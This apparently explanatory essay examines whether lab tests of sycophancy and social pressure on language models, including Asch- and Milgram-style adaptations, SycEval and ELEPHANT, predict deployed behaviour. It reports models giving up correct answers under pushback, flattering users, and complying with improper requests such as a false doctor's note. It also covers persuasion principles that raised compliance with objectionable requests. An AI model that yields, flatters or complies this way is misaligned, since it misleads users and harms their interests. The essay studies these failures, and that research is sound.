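# Do laboratory tests of social pressure predict how language models behave under pressure from real users, operators and other AI agents?

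## What is compared, and what would count as a successful prediction?

In social-pressure tests of language models, another party tries to change what a model says or does without offering new evidence. The other party may disagree, insist, claim authority, appeal to emotion or point to how many people think otherwise. Researchers count how often the model yields, meaning it gives up a correct answer, a sound judgement or a justified refusal. Many tests adapt experiments on people, either Solomon Asch's on conformity or Stanley Milgram's on obedience. Others are scripts written for chatbots, in which a user doubts a correct answer or keeps asking for something the model has refused.

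Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, face similar pressure in ordinary use. A company deciding whether to release a model, or a business choosing between two, would like to predict the model's behavior from a test score. Whether this works depends on transfer, the extent to which a laboratory result holds in deployment. A result may transfer in one respect but not in another, so it helps to specify beforehand what a test might correctly predict.

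### The Asch and Milgram experiments

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described a test of independence that was presented to students as a test of eyesight. A college student sat in a room with six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People doing this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the group was wrong, the 123 students tested gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never yielded, and a few went along nearly every time.

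Asch also varied the group. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and adding more opponents after that made little difference. Having a single truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of their former level.

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports an experiment on 40 men from in and around New Haven who thought they were taking part in a study of memory. Each man was told to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel of 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. When a man balked, the experimenter worked through four fixed prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 men continued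 to 450 volts. The other 14 broke off earlier, none of them before the 300-volt shock.

To run a version of Asch's experiment on a language model, a researcher writes made-up answers from other "participants" into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and then asks for the model's own answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly names Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge, then switches to King's College after reading answers from invented participants who all say King's.

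In language-model versions of Milgram's experiment, a script supplies the experimenter's orders to take the next step. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes an early version with prompts at each of the 30 shock levels, and *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) describes a later one that records the level at which the model withdraws. These tests are scripted, meaning that the researcher writes the pressuring messages in advance and they do not adapt to the model's arguments.

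Adapting these experiments for language models removes much of the original situation. Asch's students had to publicly contradict people sitting beside them. Milgram's men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and most believed that the last shocks were extremely painful. A model receives only a text description of the situation, which may closely resemble accounts of the original experiments in its training data.

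### Who applies the pressure in deployment

Outside the laboratory, pressure on a model comes from users, operators and other agents.

The user is the person who talks to the model. Users usually apply pressure through pushback, a turn in which they doubt, dispute or reject what the model said, or insist on their own position. For example, someone who gets a correct answer about a medicine and replies "no, my doctor told me the opposite" is pushing back, whether or not a doctor said that.

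The operator is the business or developer that deploys the model and instructs it, usually through standing instructions that the user does not see, called a system prompt. Most instructions are ordinary, and the model should follow them. An instruction becomes pressure of the kind Milgram studied when there is a reason not to obey it, as when a shop tells its assistant to say that customers have no right to a refund when they do.

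An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, alone or alongside other models. When several agents share a task, one may read that four others have already approved faulty code. This closely resembles Asch's experiment, except that the other agents may have real reasons for their view, and the model may be right to give their view weight.

Scripted disagreement roughly corresponds to pressure from users, Milgram's experiments to pressure from operators, and Asch's to pressure from other agents. This pairing is useful but loose. Users also claim authority, operators can cite what "everyone in the industry" does, and an agent that assigns work to other agents is more like Milgram's experimenter than Asch's crowd.

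### Direction, ranking, rate and cause

The weakest prediction a test can support is the direction of an effect. If models give up correct answers more often under pressure in the laboratory, they should also do so more often in deployed conversations with pushback than in comparable ones without it.

A stricter standard is that the test should rank models correctly, so that a model that yields more than another in the test also yields more in use. Someone choosing between models needs a correct ranking and may need nothing else. The ranking can be correct even if every individual score is far off.

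The rate is how often a model yields to pressure in real use. A developer needs it to judge how much harm the model will do across all its conversations, and whether a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It is also the easiest prediction to get wrong, because it depends heavily on the situation.

In Milgram's own research, obedience depended heavily on how the experiment was set up. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 variants with 740 participants. When someone else threw the switch, 37 of 40 people continued to the end. When participants chose the shock level themselves and nobody ordered them to raise it, 1 of 40 did. The overall figure was 43.6%, but this reflects Milgram's particular mix of variants more than people's general tendency to obey. Informed guesses can be just as inaccurate as predictions from a badly matched test. Milgram gave 14 psychology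 students a detailed description of his procedure and asked how many people would go to 450 volts. Their average forecast was 1.2%, and the result was 65%.

A different kind of prediction is that the same cause makes a model yield both in the test and in deployment. This matters most to someone who wants to fix the behaviour, because a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may improve the test score without changing how the model behaves in deployment.

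Asch's interviews show that one behaviour can have several causes. Some of the students who yielded most had decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others went along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, or because they took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Psychologists call it informational influence when people treat the group's answer as evidence, and normative influence when they want to fit in. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its classic studies, points out that both are possible in the artificial line task. The difference matters for predicting behaviour in other settings, because a student who doubted his own eyes would probably yield in a secret ballot too, while one who feared standing out would probably not.

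It is not clear that normative influence exists in language models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found conformity in all six recent models they tested, yet they hold that social pressure has no meaningful analogue in a language model. They borrow the terms "informational" and "normative" for two of their test settings and explicitly do not claim that a model experiences pressure.

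An experiment can establish only which part of the prompt changed the answer. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) describes a design in which each research task runs once without pressure and four more times with an inserted message, such as an email from a named senior co-author, while the data and the experimental record stay the same. Any systematic change in the model's conduct must then come from the message. Zhu and colleagues used a different control, a group whose members gave assorted wrong answers instead of the same one. Adding such participants had little effect on the tested model's accuracy, so the harm from a unanimous group came from its unanimity rather than the dialogue format. Neither design can show that real conversations contain the same pressure, or contain it at the same strength.

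### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish several ways a test of people can be good, and the same distinctions apply to tests of language models with little change.

A test is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. The Asch experiment is fairly reliable. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated it in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's figure. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average of 25%. Their own figure fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. A language model can answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next, so a single answer to a question may be partly luck. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou therefore put each question to each model 100 times alone and 100 times with each size of invented group, then compared the distributions of answers.

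A test has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. This is hard to establish for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five common ways of measuring sycophancy and found problems with each. In one test, the user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. A model that changes its answer may be deferring to the user, but it may also be so unstable that any follow-up question would have changed the answer. Tests that describe the user to the model, for example by age and profession, have a different problem, because some adjustment to the person asking is normal and welcome. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

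The question of transfer is most directly about predictive validity, which is whether a test score predicts something measured elsewhere, in this case the model's behaviour in deployment. Laboratory experiments alone cannot establish this, however careful they are, because it also requires a measurement from actual use.

A test can have predictive validity without construct validity, and the reverse. Suppose that the "Are you sure?" test measures instability rather than susceptibility to social pressure. If unstable models are also the ones that give way to real users, the test will still rank models usefully, though not for the reason its designers assumed. On the other hand, a flawless measure of conformity to a unanimous group would predict very little about a product in which the model never meets a group.

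### From a test score to a deployed rate

The gap between a test score and a deployed rate is partly a matter of arithmetic. Call a reply bad if it abandons a correct answer, flatters the user against the facts, or goes wrong in whatever other way is under study, and count yielding as the bad reply that occurs under pressure. Then:

rate of bad replies = P(pressure) × P(yielding given pressure) + P(no pressure) × P(bad reply without pressure)

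P(pressure) is the share of replies that the model writes under pressure, and P(no pressure) is the remainder. A laboratory test usually estimates only P(yielding given pressure), and only for the pressure in its script. Researchers need records of use to estimate both P(pressure) and the rate of bad replies without pressure. For example, a model can praise a weak business plan even when the user hasn't pushed for approval.

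An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a prediction. Two models, A and B, take a test in which every item applies pressure. A yields on 40% of the items and B on 20%. In deployment, 4% of replies come after some pressure, and both models yield to it as often as they did in the test. Without pressure, 2.5% of A's replies and 1.25% of B's are bad.

| Invented figures, per 100,000 replies | Model A | Model B |
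|---|---|---|
| Yielding in the laboratory test | 40% | 20% |
| Replies under pressure | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Yielding among them | 1,600 | 800 |
| Replies without pressure | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Bad replies among them | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| All bad replies | 4,000 (4%) | 2,000 (2%) |

The test ranks the models correctly and gets the ratio between them right, but its scores differ from the deployed rates by a factor of ten for both models. This is because most deployed replies involve no pressure, and the test measured only yielding under pressure, which it did perfectly. Also, 60% of the bad replies come from kinds of conversation that the test didn't cover.

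Changing one assumption is also enough to make the laboratory ranking wrong. If 4% of B's replies without pressure are bad and everything else stays the same, B produces 4,640 bad replies per 100,000, compared with A's 4,000. B is then the worse model to deploy, even though it looked twice as good in the laboratory. The test would still correctly identify which model yields more to pressure, but not which gives more bad replies. A claim that a test ranked models successfully therefore has to specify whether the ranking is by yielding to pressure or by total bad replies.

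Real pressure may well be weaker or stronger than the script's, and I have assumed neither here. If real users push more gently and A yields to them 10% of the time instead of 40%, the number of cases in which it yields falls from 1,600 to 400.

The terms may also depend on one another. Users probably push back more against a model that makes more mistakes or sounds less certain, so two models with the same users may face different amounts of pressure. Unlike user pushback, an operator's improper instruction is present in every conversation with that product, because it is in the system prompt. P(pressure) is then close to one, and a laboratory score could be much closer to the deployed rate than it would be for user pushback.

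### How well laboratory effects in psychology hold in the field

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether their laboratory findings hold in everyday life, and some have compared effects measured in both settings. The largest comparison discussed here, Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), took 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier studies). Each pair consists of the same effect measured in the laboratory and in the field, or at least under more realistic conditions.

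Overall, the two sets agreed rather well, with a correlation of .71, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation. That figure excludes one extreme pair; including it lowers the correlation to .64. Agreement differed greatly between fields. In industrial–organizational psychology, the study of people at work, the correlation was .89 across 72 pairs. In social psychology, the field of Asch's and Milgram's experiments, it was .53 across 80 pairs, or .29 with the extreme pair, which came from this field.

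Effects changed direction more often than one might expect. Of 215 laboratory effects, 30 (14%) had the opposite sign in the field, so something that raised a behaviour in one setting lowered it in the other. (Mitchell left two pairs out of this count because one of the effects in each was zero.) In social psychology, 21 of 80 effects reversed, a little over a quarter, compared with 2 of 71 in work psychology.

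Laboratory and field effects differed in size by only .01 on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of .18, slightly more than the average effect of .17. Single effects were often much larger or smaller in the field than in the laboratory, and these differences cancelled out in the average. Models A and B illustrate Mitchell's general point that the rank order of effects can be quite consistent even when their sizes differ greatly.

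Mitchell's correlations compare effects across research topics, so they are evidence about whether strong laboratory effects tend to be strong in the field. They bear only by analogy on whether the more compliant of two language models in a test will also be the more compliant in use. The 217 pairs were also not a random sample. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a similarly strong rank correlation of .73 in a later review of social science experiments, but warned that the ad hoc way researchers construct such comparisons may distort the correlation.

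Mitchell found that small laboratory effects reversed direction in the field 22.7% of the time, medium ones 6.1% and large ones 2.6%. If models behave at all similarly, a test in which pressure moves a model's answers by 40 percentage points is a better guide to the direction of the effect in real use than one in which it moves them by three.

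## Do laboratory tests of social pressure agree with one another?

Users dispute a model's answers in far more ways than a scripted test includes. If a small change to the script changes the score a lot, the score applies only to that script and cannot predict how the model will respond to objections worded differently. Tests should therefore agree with one another before anyone relies on them to predict real use. Agreement alone is not enough, because several tests can share the same flaw.

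### A pushback test, step by step

In a typical pushback test, a model answers a question, receives a rebuttal and answers again. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions, all with reference answers.

The model first answers the question without any special instructions. Another model, acting as judge, compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or erroneous (a refusal or an irrelevant reply). A scripted user then contradicts the model, arguing for a wrong answer if the model was correct and for the correct answer if it was wrong. The model replies again, and the judge marks the new reply the same way.

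The rebuttals have four levels of strength. The weakest just tells the model that it is wrong. The second adds a claim of expertise, the third a made-up justification, and the fourth a made-up citation with an abstract. The last two only loosely fit the idea of "pressure without new evidence", since the model cannot check the citation and may simply be relying on a document it shouldn't.

Each rebuttal also has an "in-context" version, which follows the model's answer in the same conversation, and a "preemptive" version, which comes in a separate conversation before the model has answered. This gives eight rebuttals per question, or 24,000 across the three models.

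Fanous and colleagues count any change between a correct and an incorrect answer as sycophancy. They call the change "progressive" if the new answer is correct and "regressive" if it is incorrect.

| Share of usable replies in *SycEval* | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.22% | 9.25% | 62.47% |
| Claude Sonnet | 39.13% | 18.31% | 57.44% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 42.32% | 14.40% | 56.71% |
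| All three | 43.52% | 14.66% | 58.19% |

Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model if every changed answer counts, and the least sycophantic if only changes from right to wrong count. Only right-to-wrong changes count as yielding here, because users need a model to correct its mistakes when they point them out. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* scores models on "correction selectivity", which means accepting correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test of resistance alone, even though it would also reject valid corrections.

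Even the right-to-wrong column understates yielding, because its percentages are shares of all usable replies, including those that followed a wrong first answer. Since 43.52% of replies moved from wrong to right, at most 56.48% followed a correct first answer. The 14.66% that moved from right to wrong therefore make up at least 26% of the replies that followed a correct answer. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 20% for Gemini, 25% for ChatGPT and 30% for Claude, though the true rates could fall in a different order.

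Another weakness of the comparison between models is that their scores rest on different sets of questions. Judging by the published counts, the analysis included about 41% of Gemini's replies to rebuttals, 67% of Claude's and 84% of ChatGPT's, and excluded the rest because they involved an erroneous answer. This could matter a lot, because roughly three quarters of all right-to-wrong changes occurred on the medical questions.

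### Two confounds in SycEval

One of *SycEval*'s main findings is that models changed their answers to algebra problems more often after preemptive rebuttals (61.75% of cases) than after in-context ones (56.52%). There was no significant difference on the medical questions. Fanous and colleagues attributed the algebra gap to the timing of the objection.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited the templates and found that they differed in more than timing. At the two weakest levels, an in-context rebuttal tells the model that it is wrong without proposing an alternative. A preemptive rebuttal has to name an alternative because there is no earlier answer to object to. The original comparison therefore mixes the effect of when the objection comes with the effect of naming an answer.

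To separate the effect of naming an answer from the effect of timing, Gupta and colleagues wrote the version that *SycEval* lacked, an in-context rebuttal that names an answer. They measured the "follow rate", the share of replies that end up matching the user's answer. Comparing the new version with the in-context rebuttal that names no answer gives the effect of naming, and comparing it with the preemptive version gives the effect of timing.

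| Change in follow rate, in percentage points | Naming an answer | Objecting before the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

When early and later objections were matched on whether they named an answer, models yielded less to the early ones in three of the five conditions, the opposite of what *SycEval* reports. A change of task cannot explain the reversal in the free-form runs, because they used *SycEval*'s questions and rebuttal templates. In the free-form runs with Llama, naming an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 points at the weakest rebuttal level. The difference was only a few points at the two strongest levels, where *SycEval*'s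 in-context rebuttals already name an answer.

The way the naming effect is measured may account for part of it. A model told only "you are wrong" has not been given the user's answer, so it is less likely to give that answer itself. The timing comparison doesn't have this problem, because both versions name an answer.

The other confound is the placement of the formatting instruction. Benchmarks usually include an instruction to answer concisely or with a single letter, for example, because a fixed format makes automatic grading easier. *SycEval* puts this instruction in the rebuttal. Gupta and colleagues moved it to the original question and compared two models on 36 multiple-choice questions that both answered correctly without pressure. Yielding rose by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, but the wording of the instruction also changed slightly. In the free-form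 test, where the wording stayed identical, moving the instruction lowered yielding by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and had no effect on Qwen3-4B.

Moving the instruction affects how models rank more than naming an answer does. Naming an answer raised every model's follow rate, whereas moving the instruction shifted two models' rates in opposite directions and changed the gap between them by almost 27 points.

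The audit covers three small open models, while *SycEval* tested large commercial ones. The audit establishes that *SycEval*'s design cannot isolate the effect of timing, but the size of the distortion in the original results is unknown. Scores also depend on how replies are sampled. For the audit, Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each prompt, with some randomness in word choice, but many tests take only the single most likely reply. In those tests, a model that yields in 20% of its replies may appear never to yield.

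### When wording matters and when it does not

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) compared a standard contradiction with 12 other pressure messages, each written independently, on the same 100 factual questions. Across 3,900 responses, they report that the models' susceptibility depended substantially on the wording.

In the same study, Qwen 3.5 4B received pressure cues either one after another over several turns or all together at the end, with the same number of opportunities to respond. It adopted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the cues were spread out. A test that puts all its pressure in one message could therefore give a very different score from one that spreads it over several turns, even in a short conversation.

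Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, appear to contradict this. They tested eight recent models from eight developers on 200 items under 13 conditions. In each conversation, the model first answered a question alone, and the user then pushed a particular answer for three turns. The push was worded identically in every condition, and only the opening varied. One condition had no opening, eight used a fallacy such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and four used an emotion such as joy or despair.

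The openings made almost no difference. Plain repetition led models to adopt the pushed answer in 15.0% of conversations, and the fallacies and emotional appeals did so slightly less often. To compare the influences on yielding, Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model and removed one factor at a time. The full model's fit was 0.523, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the overall average. Removing the kind of task lowered the fit by 0.485, removing the language model's identity lowered it by 0.139, and removing the type of pressure lowered it by 0.009.

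These results are easier to reconcile if "wording" covers several different things. Yang and colleagues varied the rhetoric around a fixed claim, Gupta and colleagues varied whether the user made a specific claim at all, and Dutta and colleagues varied how the pressure was spread over the conversation. A message written from scratch can also differ in how directly it contradicts the model. It seems that a test can vary its rhetoric quite freely, but must keep the content of the pressure and its position in the conversation constant. However, the studies also used different models, and the large recent ones that Yang and colleagues tested may be less sensitive to wording than Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B.

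The eight models adopted the answer they were pushed to accept in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, 6.4% of those about puzzles where a single clue refuted it, and 29.7% of those about puzzles where refuting it required combining many clues. An overall rate of yielding therefore depends on how many hard puzzles the researcher included, much as Milgram's pooled obedience figure depended on which variants he ran.

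These failures do not all have the same cause. Yang and colleagues used a model's first answers to each puzzle in the other conditions to estimate whether it could solve that puzzle. On the hardest puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. Most of this yielding is closer to accepting a confident answer to a question one cannot solve than to abandoning an answer one knows is right. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reason at maximum length, adoption on these puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. A developer who read the original scores as a social weakness might have tried to train the models to be more assertive, when they mainly needed more reasoning to check the claim.

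Rates can shift even when the script stays the same. Dutta and colleagues ran eight small models on 1,500 questions, kept the questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, and counted how often four turns of pressure made it adopt a false answer. They then repeated the test on 300 hand-checked questions. The rate for Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 55.4% to 40.7%, while the rate for the 2B version rose from 89.7% to 92.2%. But the larger Qwen 3.5 models yielded less than the smaller ones both times, and the same three of the eight models had the lowest rates. The question sets overlapped, so this is a fairly weak check, but it supports using such tests to rank models roughly more than to estimate a rate.

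### Different behaviours under one name

The tests above mostly concern facts and problems with a correct answer, but researchers use "sycophancy" much more broadly. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts them by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a checkable error, and only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for their work.

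Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts disagreed, however, about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Most included open flattery, but they were divided on softened criticism and a reassuring tone. A company could therefore truthfully say it had reduced sycophancy under one definition while its model remained just as sycophantic under another.

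*ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for open-ended advice, measures social sycophancy, which its developers define as excessive protection of a person's desired self-image. Even when the user doesn't push back, a model can do this by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance, accepting a doubtful description of the situation or taking the user's side in a moral conflict. Across general requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where the writer was clearly in the wrong, 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did. When the researchers presented a moral conflict from each side, the models tended to affirm whichever side the user had taken.

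Comparing models with people gives the measure a reference point where no correct answer exists, but it also makes those people's answers the standard. People who answer strangers on a forum devoted to judging them are probably blunter than a friend or counsellor would be, so a different comparison group would give a different amount of "excess".

A model can resist pressure about facts and still be sycophantic about a user's self-image. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a false claim from a supposed expert to 1,302 multiple-choice questions and found that GPT-5 adopted the claimed answer only 4% of the time. But Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. These results would favor GPT-5 for checking medical facts but count against it for discussing a marriage.

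Ye and colleagues point out another conflict between tests, in which *SycEval* ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model and *ELEPHANT* ranks it as the least. Much of this conflict may arise because *SycEval* also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one as sycophancy. If only changes from right to wrong are counted, Gemini is the least sycophantic model in *SycEval* too.

Yang and colleagues tested several of these behaviours with the same models and the same pressure. The models gave up easily checked facts in 1.3% of conversations, endorsed one side of a contested policy in 13.1%, and endorsed a user's personal choice in 77.0%. Endorsing a personal choice may be reasonable, so the last figure is hard to interpret as a failure rate. But the gap between the figures makes a test of whether a model sticks to facts a poor guide to how it responds when someone wants approval for a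 decision.

A more direct check is whether models that score high on one test also score high on another. *Syco-bench* has four parts, which measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, shifts its position to match the user's, favours an idea because the user claims it as their own, and plays along with delusional statements. The *Syco-bench* website presents a matrix of correlations between these parts and describes the relationships as "generally weak". *PARROT* reports that the correlations are below .3, but its source is the website, not independent tests. The website's written summary doesn't mention .3, so the figure is probably Celebi and colleagues' reading of the matrix.

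The *Syco-bench* summary offers two explanations. The parts may measure separate aspects of sycophancy, or some may not measure sycophancy well. Measurement error is also a possible cause. If two tests are noisy, the correlation between their scores will be lower than the correlation between the qualities they measure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

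If the true correlation between two behaviours is .6 and each test has a reliability of .5, meaning that half the variation in its scores is noise, the observed correlation will be .6 × .5 = .3. Weak correlations therefore don't prove that the behaviours are separate unless each test gives stable scores. Either way, someone choosing a model can't use a score on one test to predict the others well.

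*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) examined how people perceive sycophancy, which Batzner and colleagues had found missing from earlier studies. In three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their answers fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In the two studies that used the final eight-item scale, agreement and obsequiousness correlated at .61 in one and .49 in the other, while excitement's correlations with the other two ranged from .26 to .37.

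Raters tended to trust a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Complaints about sycophancy may therefore be mostly about flattery, even if uncritical agreement does more damage. However, the raters were reading other people's conversations, and people may find flattery harder to notice when it is about their own work.

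Rehani and colleagues then asked three language models to apply the scale to 838 conversations. Like human raters, the models distinguished chatbots instructed to be sycophantic from chatbots instructed to challenge the user, but they exaggerated some of the differences. On the five-point scale, human raters scored the two kinds of chatbot about 0.4 points apart on excitement, while the models scored them around 2 points apart. Most large tests now rely on models to grade the replies, so two tests of the same behaviour can also disagree because of how the replies were graded.

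### How long a result lasts

Companies replace models every few months, so a test result also has to hold for later models. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies, released over about three years. Each conversation followed a script of four increasingly insistent user turns. In one, the user claimed that 5 × 9 is 54, in another they wanted a doctor's note for a sick day they had not taken, and in a third they wanted encouragement to quit work and trade shares.

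Parikh used these three scenes to develop a scheme for labelling replies, which six language models then applied. The main label recorded whether the tested model held its position or "folded" at any point. The six models' labels agreed closely with Parikh's own on 198 conversations not used as examples in the scheme. He then wrote six new scenes and preregistered the analysis by recording his predictions and methods before running it. Each tested model went through each scene twice, and the two runs gave the same outcome about nine times in ten.

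Newer and more capable models folded less often. The rank correlation between how often a model folded and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure that combines many benchmarks, was −0.64 in the original scenes and −0.69 in the new ones. Within companies, the correlations were −0.58 and −0.83. Capability and release date are so closely correlated (0.92) that Parikh could not determine which one matters. As he notes, Perez and colleagues had earlier found that sycophancy grew with model size, though they used a different kind of test.

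This replication is good evidence for a ranking of model generations, but the exact rates are much less stable. Models gave in during 22% of the original conversations and 34% of the new ones. Parikh also kept only new scenes on which a trial group of models disagreed, because a scene that every model handles the same way cannot distinguish between them. This selection makes the test better at ranking models, but the resulting rates don't measure how often models give in to ordinary users.

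Rankings between companies depended partly on one scene, in which a nursing student announces a plan to leave in the final semester to run an online shop and asks the model to be happy for them. Models folded in 83% of these conversations, typically by apologising for their earlier warnings. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded both times, and seven of them folded in no other scene. Many people would consider the apology kind, or at least harmless. For the three scenes about risky plans, Parikh had a group of models check whether each fold endorsed the plan or only withdrew a warning. Counting only endorsements in these scenes left the correlation with capability at −0.67 in both sets, so the trend across generations does not depend on how one judges the apology.

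The scenes also differ in how much they test sustained pressure. When a model wrote the doctor's note, it did so in its first reply 94% of the time, before the user had insisted. A single-turn test would have caught this compliance with an improper request.

*PARROT* points to a similar change over time. GPT-4 adopted the false expert's answer in 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 4%, so a prediction for OpenAI's later models based on the older score would have been twenty times too high. The trend is not perfectly regular. In Parikh's tests, Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards held their position in every conversation until Claude Opus 5.5, which gave in both times in the nursing student scene and once in another.

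Two studies on persuasion allow a closer comparison between generations of models. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven principles from research on persuading people, including appeals to authority, scarcity and shared identity, would make GPT-4o mini comply with requests it should refuse. Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.3% without a principle to 72.0% with one.

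Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), used 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The seven persuasion principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. Each principle increased compliance in all three models, and 19 of these 21 increases were statistically significant.

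The effect therefore had the same direction in the newer models, but it shrank from about 39 points to 16. The drop could be due to the newer models or to the different requests, since the 2025 study included a fairly harmless request to insult the user and the 2026 study did not. Testing both generations of models on the same requests would be necessary to separate the two explanations.

The relative strength of the principles also changed. An appeal to scarcity raised compliance with the insult request by 72 points in 2025 and by 9 points in 2026. Meincke and colleagues caution against ranking the principles from such figures, because the effects depended heavily on their wording of each one. Yang and colleagues' finding that authority and emotion added nothing does not necessarily contradict these results, because they added rhetoric to a user who was already insisting, while Meincke and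 colleagues compared persuasion with a neutral request.

The compliance rates in the 2026 study also partly reflect its design. After a pilot, the researchers kept only requests that the models neither always refused nor always granted, which left room for persuasion to visibly raise or lower compliance. The rates of 35.3% and 51.3% therefore don't estimate how often these models would comply with the improper requests that users actually make.

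## Does scripted disagreement match what real users do?

The tests described so far apply pressure in nearly every conversation, and researchers choose what the user says and when. Real users decide whether to reply, whether to object and what to object to. Comparing scripted disagreement with real disagreement requires records of real conversations.

### Pushback in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) contains figures on pushback and sycophancy in deployment. The company, which develops the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from its chat service in March and April 2026 and filtered out repeat users, leaving about 639,000. A language model used to sort the conversations then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Just over three quarters of these were about health, careers,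 relationships or money.

A classifier also labeled Claude's side of each conversation as sycophantic or not, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, after hearing only one side, would count as sycophantic. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

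Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in 15% on average across the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. These two sycophancy rates must cover all the domains together, because both are below the 25% rate for relationship conversations alone.

In Anthropic's data, Claude gives way more often under pressure, as models do in laboratory tests. The data pool Claude's conversations and include no other company's models, so they can't show whether the tests rank models correctly. They also can't confirm the laboratory rates, which measure something different. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", whereas the 18% figure in Anthropic's data covers sycophancy of any kind at any point in a conversation.

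### Does the pushback cause the sycophancy?

Pushback wasn't randomly assigned in these conversations, so the people who pushed back may have brought different problems. Relationship conversations, for example, had both more pushback and more sycophancy. But they can explain only a small part of the difference in sycophancy. If pushback had no effect and sycophancy depended only on whether the conversation was about a relationship, relationships would make up about 16% of the conversations with pushback and 11% of those without. The sycophancy rates would then be about 9.7% with pushback and 8.9% without, instead of 18% and 9%.

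Differences within a domain are harder to rule out. Someone determined to hear that an ex-partner was to blame may push back more, and may also describe events from the start in a way that invites agreement. In that case, Claude might have been just as sycophantic even if the person had never objected.

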